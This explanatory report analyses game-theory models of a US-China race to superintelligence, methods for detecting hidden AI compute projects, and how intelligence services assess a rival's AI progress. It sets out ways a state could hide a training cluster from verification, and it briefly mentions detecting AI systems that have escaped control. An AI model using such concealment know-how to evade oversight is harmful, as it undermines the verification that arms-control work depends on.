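For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table applies the same formulas to a few values of C, first for evenly matched states and then for a leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike. The names in brackets come from the paper.

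| Cost of losing control (C) | States level | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (Preemption) | Both race (Preemption) |
| 3 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Leader pauses, follower races (Subversion) |
| 5 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
| 10 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

A theft that wiped out the lead would move the two states from the right-hand column to the middle one. At a cost of 5, the theft would turn a dependable pause into one that needs trust. At a cost of 3, it might help, because a follower that has caught up has less to gain from a gamble and would pause if the other state did. So this model doesn't support a general rule that theft makes states less careful.

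Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model can represent a state for which disaster would be worse than victory would be good, though Roussel and colleagues present this as an advance in their own model. If the winner takes all, a C of 8.9 is equivalent to an enmity of about 0.1, because the state minds defeat about a tenth as much as disaster. Two evenly matched states with that enmity would take no precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in Roussel and colleagues' model they reach the point where each would pause whatever the other does.

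The main difference between the models is the choices they give states. In the older model, a state can win by being slightly less careful than its rival, so each can keep undercutting the other until neither takes any care. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states can't make small cuts. Any departure from a full pause immediately brings a 15 per cent risk, and the other side may still win by luck. The hopeful result therefore depends on an all-or-nothing choice, and Roussel and colleagues concede that a third option, racing with more attention to safety, would be more realistic. The result also assumes that a pausing state can still build superintelligence without any risk.

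The paper also argues that leaders increasingly see the harm from a disaster as great. It cites open letters, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023. Most of this evidence is American or British, and little of it shows what Chinese leaders would give up to avoid a disaster. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

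### Slowing down together

States in both of those models choose once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment, and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced firm stays within the level that safety research has reached. Beyond that level, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as safety research.

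Suppose that a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, a rate of disaster, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays too well for permanent pacing to last.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is unstable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.
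- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves.

In one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9. Firms that start level would each earn about 16 per cent more from permanent pacing than from permanent racing. But if a firm slightly ahead slows down to let a committed racer catch up, it ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had kept racing. Pacing becomes more attractive when safety research is faster, the danger is greater or firms are more patient.

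Firms can enforce pacing if each threatens to race forever once it catches the other cheating. But if firms can hide new models for some time before releasing them, a cheat can build a head start before its rival reacts. When the danger is between the two cutoffs, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. With the example's profit figures and a constant rate of disaster, by the paper's formula, pacing can survive a delay about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. When the danger is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. A covert national project might mean a far longer delay than a firm's, since its government need never release anything.

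*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is about firms that can stop but never restart. Both firms may race until disaster if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Quicker detection doesn't always help, because a firm that can soon confirm its rival's stop may prefer to wait and let the rival stop first. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can prevent both firms from stopping immediately, while even better monitoring would make that possible again.

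Armstrong and colleagues found that information adds to the danger, while these two papers mostly find that it helps. The papers model different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong a rival is and then make a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival is doing and can respond. Learning that a rival has not sped up could therefore encourage a state to show restraint, even if learning that the rival is only a month behind would discourage it.

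The effect of a shrinking lead also depends on the model. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research, not on how close the race is. A theft that let the follower catch up would not by itself increase the risk, although it would reduce the leader's profit. The link between a smaller lead and less care is strongest in models where finishing first decides the whole outcome.

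### How solid the premises are

America's average lead of seven months may not give it a decisive advantage. It could do so if, in that time, AI systems took over AI research and rapidly improved themselves, which many writers call an "intelligence explosion". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take that possibility seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent, and others who expect espionage to erase any advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also disputes that a lead in AI would last.

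Restraint is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. In Roussel and colleagues' model, lowering that advantage from 1 to 0.7 cuts the two thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Easy theft has a similar effect, since a state gains less by being first if its rival can copy the result a month later. But a careful winner doesn't remove the danger if the race continues, because the loser may still build a system recklessly. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this possibility.

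Most of the models simply assume that safety work slows development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, arguing that competing powers will do too little work on making AI obey its designers if that work slows the growth of its abilities. But the states in that model care only about their own capability and their rival's, so the model's assumptions guarantee that they race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a more concrete reason why safety and speed conflict, which is that firms have limited resources and can't spend the same resources on both. In its model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed.

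Developers have reason to do some safety work even in a race, though. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, *AI arms race*, pointed out that systems need a certain amount of safety to work in the real world; an army, for example, has little use for a model that ignores orders. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the rate at which developers learn to make AI safe as fixed and equal for both sides, but suggests letting them raise it by spending more on research. A rich state could then gain some safety by spending more money instead of taking more time. Money can't replace precautions that consist of waiting, such as a long test before release or a pause after an accident, and a close race threatens those most.

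Rival states may misjudge how far ahead or behind they are. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Mistakes in either direction are harmful. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with enmity set at 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster when 60 per cent would have been enough to win. Officials who exaggerate a rival's progress to win a budget could have the same effect.

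### Is it rational to race?

One argument for racing is that a state can't stop its rival by stopping itself. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two evenly matched states that both race each have an even chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 15 per cent. If one of them pauses alone, its chance of winning falls to 18 per cent, while the risk of disaster falls only to about 12 per cent.

The rival's victory might also be much worse than an ordinary defeat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who predicted a government AGI project, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Someone who shares that fear can reasonably accept a real risk of disaster to keep the rival from winning. If the rival is also more careless, its victory is more likely to lead to disaster too. American officials have made a related argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*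 quotes Vice President JD Vance's claim in Paris that only American leadership can "safeguard American AI".

Aschenbrenner also argued that a "healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can "cash in" some of it to take time for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. Armstrong and colleagues' formula directly supports this argument. A state can also protect its lead without skipping any tests, by improving its security or denying its rival chips. Aschenbrenner called the alternative, a safety treaty, "fanciful", and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes that remark as an example of the view it disputes.

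However, his two arguments work against each other. The more a state fears its rival's victory, the less of its lead it will give up for safety. In the formula, a state with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.4 if enmity is 1. Leaders who had justified years of racing by the danger of coming second would have to slow down just when victory seemed close, without knowing exactly how far ahead they were or whether theft had already reduced their lead.

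Rendall and colleagues add that racing uses up time in which researchers might learn to control superintelligence, and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on the problem. They think China isn't racing yet, but that American racing could provoke it to start. Racing also raises the risk of war. They doubt that an American victory would be safe, since a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for controlling superintelligence.

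Racing can also be rational for each competitor and still leave all of them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Critics of a pause often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if it were sure the other would too.

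Some people building frontier models talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered "I think so", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither was speaking for a government, and such statements are easy to make while no agreement is on offer.

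Which dilemma the states face depends mostly on how much worse a disaster would be than losing the race. If a disaster could mean human extinction, a government would keep racing against a rival it could see had stopped only if it thought disaster very unlikely or valued winning very highly. There is a strong case for racing rather than stopping alone, but a much weaker one for racing when both states could stop together and check on each other.

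## Finding a hidden AI project by its chips, power and buildings

Two states that want to slow AI development together must each be able to tell whether the other is secretly continuing. Diplomats call the tools for monitoring a state without its permission, such as satellites and signal interception, "national technical means". Secrecy can hide an AI project's name, budget and purpose, but training frontier models also requires tens of thousands of chips, a building to house them, and electricity and cooling.

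Researchers often measure such projects in H100-equivalents, because some chips are far more powerful than others. One H100-equivalent is the processing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips by comparing how many low-precision calculations they can do per second, so a Google chip that does 2.3 times as many as an H100 is counted as 2.3 H100-equivalents. A state that wanted to reach the frontier might plausibly start with 100,000 H100s.

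### What a large project gives away

An H100 and its share of the server around it draw 1,275 watts, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts (MW). Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total nearer 150 MW because the chips also need network switches. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 5,000 H100s need about as much power as 5,500 American homes. 100,000 H100s would therefore use about as much as 110,000 homes, which is all the homes in a city of about 275,000 people, assuming 2.5 people per home.

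An analyst with access to a utility's records would look for a big load that barely changes between day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) warns that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern. Getting the records also takes the utility's cooperation or espionage. A state could hide the load by generating its own electricity off the grid or, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests, by putting the chips inside a power station.

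A hidden AI project could stay off the grid by using naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so one large reactor or a few smaller ones could run 100,000 H100s. But the site would then have to get rid of nearly 400 MW of heat instead of 130, because reactors typically give off about two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity.

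Satellites can photograph cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can detect the heat from chips. Wasil and colleagues think this heat is difficult to mask, but they list ways to do it, such as burying the data centre or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

Construction is also visible from orbit, and it usually produces permits and company documents. Epoch AI has used such documents and satellite images to find sites that house about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. But it was looking for large commercial sites, and few of their owners were trying to hide them. A government can waive the permits and call the building a warehouse. Teague and colleagues think disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building is the easiest option, since equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and staff can come and go without raising suspicion.

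Network links reveal little about a hidden AI project. If training takes place at a single site, the traffic between chips stays inside the building. Someone tapping the cables outside would see only occasional transfers of data and software, and the operators can stop even those by disconnecting the site from the internet.

A state might also notice that a rival's researchers have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project partly because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. This clue is weaker in AI, because American companies already withhold much of their best work. It might be more useful for Chinese laboratories, which still publish a lot. But a careful government could let its recruits keep publishing minor papers, or hire graduates nobody abroad is watching. Only two of the eight verification proposals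 that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include monitoring where researchers work.

Finally, engineers, contractors and local residents may know that a site's stated purpose is false, and a foreign government can offer them money and protection for reporting it. Wasil and colleagues point to the American financial regulator's scheme, which paid three whistleblowers $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. But staff on a secret military project risk far worse than losing their jobs, and their employer can keep the team small and cut off its contact with outsiders.

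### How small a site can escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten assess three detection methods at four sizes of facility. The table gives their ratings for a facility that nobody is trying to hide, with sizes in H100-equivalents.

| Method | Access needed | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Airspace | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails |
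| Electricity records | Cooperation from the utility | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Fails |

If the state actively hides the facility, all three methods work only partly at 100,000 and fail at the smaller sizes. A hostile state would also refuse its rival access to its airspace and utilities, leaving the rival with satellites and spies.

Smaller sites are harder to spot by satellite mainly because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 MW and fits in a building of some 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers or large chillers would look odd on a building that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with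 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10,000 figure depends largely on one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. Four is very few, and such a test can only use data centres whose locations are already known. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources.

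Scher and Thiergart describe how a state could stay under the limit by splitting 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000, each using about 6 MW, and training a single model across all of them. Google has already trained models across several data centres. Splitting the work makes training less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart think a state bent on cheating could easily afford to pay 30 per cent more. An eavesdropper might also notice the training traffic on the cables between sites, unless the state used its own lines. Because small sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings.

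### Counting the chips

Chips are easier to track than buildings because so few companies can make them. The main bottlenecks are TSMC, the three firms that make the fast memory for AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. In principle, an outsider could count the chips these companies have helped to make and subtract those with known owners to find how many could be in a hidden project.

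Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data:

- The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips.
- Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, which leaves 4.5 million.
- Of these, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.
- Koopmanschap and Barten judge that much of the 4.5 million could also be traced, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

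They treat this last figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

"Chips" here almost certainly means H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which would make the total about 20 million. Epoch AI counts 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as about 250,000 H100-equivalents, so anyone searching for the missing million could be looking for just 400,000 physical chips, if they were all Blackwells.

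The reduction from 4.5 million to one million is a judgement, though probably in the right direction. Epoch AI thinks many of the untraced chips belong to small cloud companies, to projects that governments outside the United States openly sponsor, and to firms such as Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April it found about a million H100-equivalents wrongly included among the unlisted owners, an error about as large as the final remainder.

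The bound also holds only if a hidden cluster would use chips with no known owner. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not where they are or what they are used for. Five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and any of them could set aside 100,000 chips for a secret government project without changing Epoch's ownership totals. The bound is therefore almost useless to a Chinese analyst worried about a covert American project.

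It is more informative about China, but smuggling complicates it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers evading American export controls had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so they are probably among the 3.36 million with other or unknown owners. If the highest estimate is right, smuggled chips alone would exceed the supposed bound of a million.

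Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of chip diversion and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. But Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told lawmakers that diversion is "a fact", according to Quartz. Trade figures support Kessler. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, but indictments and press investigations also point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found much smaller purchases too, with Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts.

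Adding the median smuggling estimate to the 1.12 million gives China about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (range 1.4 to 2.7 million). This is a better upper limit for a Chinese project than one million, but it is very generous because Chinese companies need many of those chips for their own models and customers. The total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

China's own chip production makes the ceiling less reliable. By early 2026, Huawei had become China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia draw on the revenue the company reports to investors, but Huawei is not listed on any stock exchange and could supply a secret customer without publishing the sale. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can yet build a covert factory for frontier chips because such factories are too large and complex. A known factory could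 still make more chips than outsiders think. The ceiling also rises every year as Huawei makes more chips.

Even a perfectly accurate upper bound of a million H100-equivalents would not reassure a rival much, because a tenth of that could be enough to train a frontier model. A million in one place would need well over 1,000 MW of power, and a site that large would be very hard to hide from satellites. Sites with 10,000 to 100,000 are more worrying, because they are small enough to fit within the unexplained remainder and might escape satellites if the state hid them well.

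### Under the sea and under the ground

Data centres on the seabed already exist. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial undersea data centres off Hainan. But Microsoft's capsule used only 240 kilowatts. Teague and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares. No one has verifiably run 2 MW in a single capsule under water.

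Power and cooling would be manageable for an undersea data centre, since existing submarine cables carry far more electricity than it would need and the sea is cold. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land can often fix these faults by reseating a connector or cleaning a fibre, but nobody can do that in a sealed capsule 35 metres down. A state could instead install plenty of spare equipment and accept the cost and delay.

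The heat from an undersea cluster might be invisible from above. If a cluster 100 metres wide releases 200 MW into a current of 0.17 metres per second, and the heat mixes through a depth of 10 metres, about 170 cubic metres of water pass the cluster each second and warm by roughly 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Most coastal currents are faster, so the warming would usually be smaller. In still water the heat builds up, and Teague and colleagues estimate that 150 MW could warm the surface of a lake by 0.7°C to 2.4°C. The warming of a small, calm lake might therefore reveal a hidden data centre, although Joe Webster suggested that a lake near Beijing Military City could partly mask the heat of one.

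Microphones might pick up the hum of the cluster's transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A state's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometres from its coast, so a rival would probably have to plant its microphones illegally. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency.

The best time to detect an undersea project is during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay heavy power cables. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the few shipyards that can make large pressure vessels. But someone has to be watching at the time, and a state could pass off the work as an ordinary commercial project. If the capsules needed regular repairs, ships would have to keep returning, which would give observers more chances to notice the project.

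Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely go underground, where technicians can reach broken machines. It could use an old mine, or disguise the digging as mining, and generate its own power. It would still have to release heat through vents or into water, and bring in tens of thousands of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that seismic sensors can detect vibrations from underground fans and compressors. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't search a whole country. The operators can also dampen the vibrations.

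### What physical signs cannot reveal

Finding a building full of AI chips doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. They could be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or running military simulations. Scher and Thiergart think that outsiders would struggle to tell these apart by measuring power use, especially if the operators were trying to fool them. Telling them apart more reliably would require inspectors or monitoring devices on site, which need the owner's agreement. Satellites also can't show whether a model works well, so intelligence services have to judge that from other evidence.

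A covert project could also use part of a well-known commercial data centre whose location, owner and power supply are all public. Every physical sign would then have an innocent explanation, and perhaps only people inside the company would know that one hall was being used for something else.

Reaching a given level of performance also takes fewer chips over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed. If that compute keeps halving about every eight months, a model that took 100,000 H100s to train would take about 10,000 just over two years later, which is around the smallest cluster satellites can find. A small hidden project would not necessarily catch up with the leaders, because rivals with more chips can use the same methods to build something better. But the number of places that could secretly train a model above some fixed level of danger grows every year.

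Running a finished model takes fewer chips still. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could reveal AI systems that have escaped control, said a frontier-capable system needs at least 8 to 16 chips, or 72 or more for some designs. A state that had stolen a model's weights could therefore run a copy without building anything a satellite would notice. Seventy-two H100s would draw about 90 kilowatts, less than the smallest facility in Koopmanschap and Barten's table, which satellites, aircraft and electricity records all fail to detect.

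## How intelligence services judge a rival's progress

A state that knows about a rival's AI programme still has to work out how large the programme is, how capable its best unreleased system is, and what the rival's leaders intend to do with it. It has to judge each of these separately, because a government can own a vast number of chips and use them badly, or have an excellent model and want it only for improving factories and commercial software.

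Satellites and chip counts help mostly with size. The table covers an analyst's other main sources.

| Source | Size of the programme | Best unreleased system | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models, and tests of them | Little | A minimum, since the developer can do at least this well | Little |
| Papers and patents | Sometimes the chips used for one model | Methods, often months old | Uses that somebody has thought of |
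| Hiring | Rough staff numbers | Problems a team is working on | Skills that managers want |
| Procurement records | Servers and chips bought openly | Little | Who the customers are |
| Official texts | Budgets and targets | Almost nothing | What leaders are willing to say |
| Intercepted communications | Orders, deliveries, complaints about shortages | Test results that staff discuss | Instructions and private arguments |
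| Human sources | Whatever one insider can see | Possibly first-hand use of the system | What bosses say behind closed doors |

Released models are the easiest evidence to get, but that evidence quickly becomes outdated. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. It fell because American companies had released better models. Tests can also miss things, and the House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

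Procurement records and patents show activity but not results. NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot* describes how analysts at Recorded Future, a security company, studied the Chinese military's purchases. They could often see it buying generative AI models and servers, but not always what for. They also found that a Chinese ordnance academy had applied for a patent on training a military model with several kinds of intelligence, but the application doesn't show that the model was ever built. China has tightened control over information about such purchases, so an analyst who sees fewer of them can't easily tell whether the military is buying less or hiding more.

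Intelligence services can learn much about an unreleased system only from insiders and their messages, and the United States may be weak at gathering this information. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2025 that American spies' penetration of Chinese technology companies was "still quite low", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. He thought they had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress.

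### What the two governments have said

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI about a page in its March *Annual Threat Assessment*. The agencies called China the "most capable competitor" and wrote that it aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030. They did not need secret intelligence to judge China's aims, since Beijing published the 2030 goal in its 2017 national AI plan. The AI section does not estimate China's compute, how many months China trails, or what Chinese developers have not released.

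Agencies can give precise estimates in public. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the agencies' assessment to the Senate in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026). She estimated that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, but gave no such figure for AI. The agencies may have figures that they keep classified, or they may have none they trust.

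US intelligence agencies changed the wording and emphasis of their AI assessments between 2025 and 2026, but neither change shows that they had learned more about Chinese laboratories. In 2025, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. American analysts use that phrase for probabilities of about 95 per cent or more. In 2026 the agencies stated the aim without the phrase. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was far more prominent in the 2026 assessment than in the previous two.

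China's fullest public statement came from Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence and secret police service. In an article posted on 13 September 2026, he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capability. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws quickly and in bulk and link them into complete attacks, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and that he left out China's own offensive hacking.

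The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* called Chen's article one of the clearest accounts of how China assesses the dangers of AI. But Chen was mostly worried about political control. The first of his six risks was that "hostile forces" would use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. He also complained about foreign technology controls and closed models. An official who wants tighter security at home has reason to emphasise the foreign threat, as do American agencies that want money for AI. The article is good evidence of what worries the ministry, or at least of what it wants others to think worries it, but poor evidence of what Chinese spies know about American laboratories.

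Official texts are also easy to read selectively. In David Cowhig's translation, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen tells officials in a single sentence to mobilise resources nationwide and to emphasise an "application-oriented approach". Matthew Johnson could quote the first instruction as evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI, and Kyle Chan could quote the second as evidence that it mainly wants useful applications. Chan was the lead author of RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), which lists economic goals such as making AI a $100 billion industry by 2030. However, a state that builds data centres for industry can later use them for something else, and outsiders may not learn of the decision for months.

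### Watching China from open sources

In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried to find out from public information alone who in China was working towards general AI. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described work at some 30 organisations on ordinary machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. The researchers avoided the term AGI because they thought it tied the subject too closely to human intelligence. They looked for any software that could work on its own in unfamiliar situations.

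They also built a database and a prototype "watchboard", which was meant to alert analysts to developments in Chinese AI and perhaps forecast them. They wrote that the United States had no such system for science and technology.

The CSET researchers chose organisations by their professional standing, achievements, published research and declared aims. These criteria favour established institutions such as Baidu and Alibaba and could miss a young company with few publications. The researchers conceded that they might have overlooked a breakthrough "happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight". DeepSeek, founded in Hangzhou the following year, fitted that description almost exactly.

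Later open-source work has focused more on hardware. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, published the addresses, operating status, computing capacity and main backers of 207 Chinese AI data centres, according to The Washington Times (2025). Epoch AI has also estimated who owns the world's AI chips. Analysts can judge size far better from this work than from CSET's list, but they can learn almost nothing from it about what the models can do.

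It is not publicly known whether the American government now has a working watchboard. In August 2026, CNAS was still recommending that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which suggests its researchers didn't think an adequate one existed.

### DeepSeek as an intelligence surprise

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, it released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's first reasoning model, and DeepSeek said its models had cost far less to develop than American ones.

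Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's work with national security agencies, recalled that the company briefed senior American officials before launching its first reasoning model and told them it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later. OpenAI's timing was right, but it had expected an American company to catch up first. Expectations outside OpenAI were vaguer. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations said the assumption had been that American AI was "far ahead".

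Warner said that DeepSeek caught the intelligence agencies "off guard". Outsiders can't easily check this because most of what the agencies knew is classified. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot in autumn 2024, so at least part of the government knew about the company. But senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The piece infers that the agencies never turned what they knew into a warning. That is plausible, though officials also sometimes ignore warnings.

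The same piece argues that anyone who looked could have seen the signs. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek since 2023, describing its pursuit of AGI and its "massive" office of 1,950 square metres, and Hangzhou subsidised compute generously. These clues are weaker than they seem in hindsight. An office that size isn't massive, and an analyst who flagged every Chinese start-up with AGI ambitions and a flattering press profile would have produced a long list. The technical evidence was better. The research firm SemiAnalysis had already published several pieces on what DeepSeek could do, and anyone could test its earlier models.

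For some time after the release, officials in Washington also didn't know how good DeepSeek's model was or what it had taken to build. Warner asked reporters whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Anyone could download R1 and test it, but the cost and hardware were harder to verify. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had cut down to comply with American export rules. The policy analyst Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress that if DeepSeek had used H100s, saying so would mean confessing to something illegal under American law. DeepSeek therefore had a strong reason to name the H800 whether or not it had used other chips. DeepSeek was also accused of distilling American models, which would make R1 a poorer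 guide to what its engineers could do alone.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that DeepSeek had bought most of its chips while selling them to China was still legal, and that its chief executive still called access to compute his main obstacle. Some early reactions therefore went too far the other way in treating DeepSeek as proof that chips no longer mattered or that export controls had failed.

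Few American analysts would now assume that only another American company could match a new method within months. In July 2025, the Trump administration ordered the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to assess regularly how fast they were adopting AI compared with competitors such as China. The order concerned the use of AI rather than its invention, and knowledge of China's use was also poor. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, said there was a "huge gap" in understanding how far China had used DeepSeek for military and intelligence purposes.

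### Two Cold War errors

On 20 September 1949, a CIA memorandum gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb on 29 August. An American weather plane had collected radioactive debris from the explosion on 3 September, but scientists were still identifying it.

American analysts had relied heavily on estimates of how much uranium the Soviet Union could get, and the estimates were too low. They also could not allow for what Soviet scientists had learned from spies, because they hadn't discovered the theft. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians still argue about how much time this saved.

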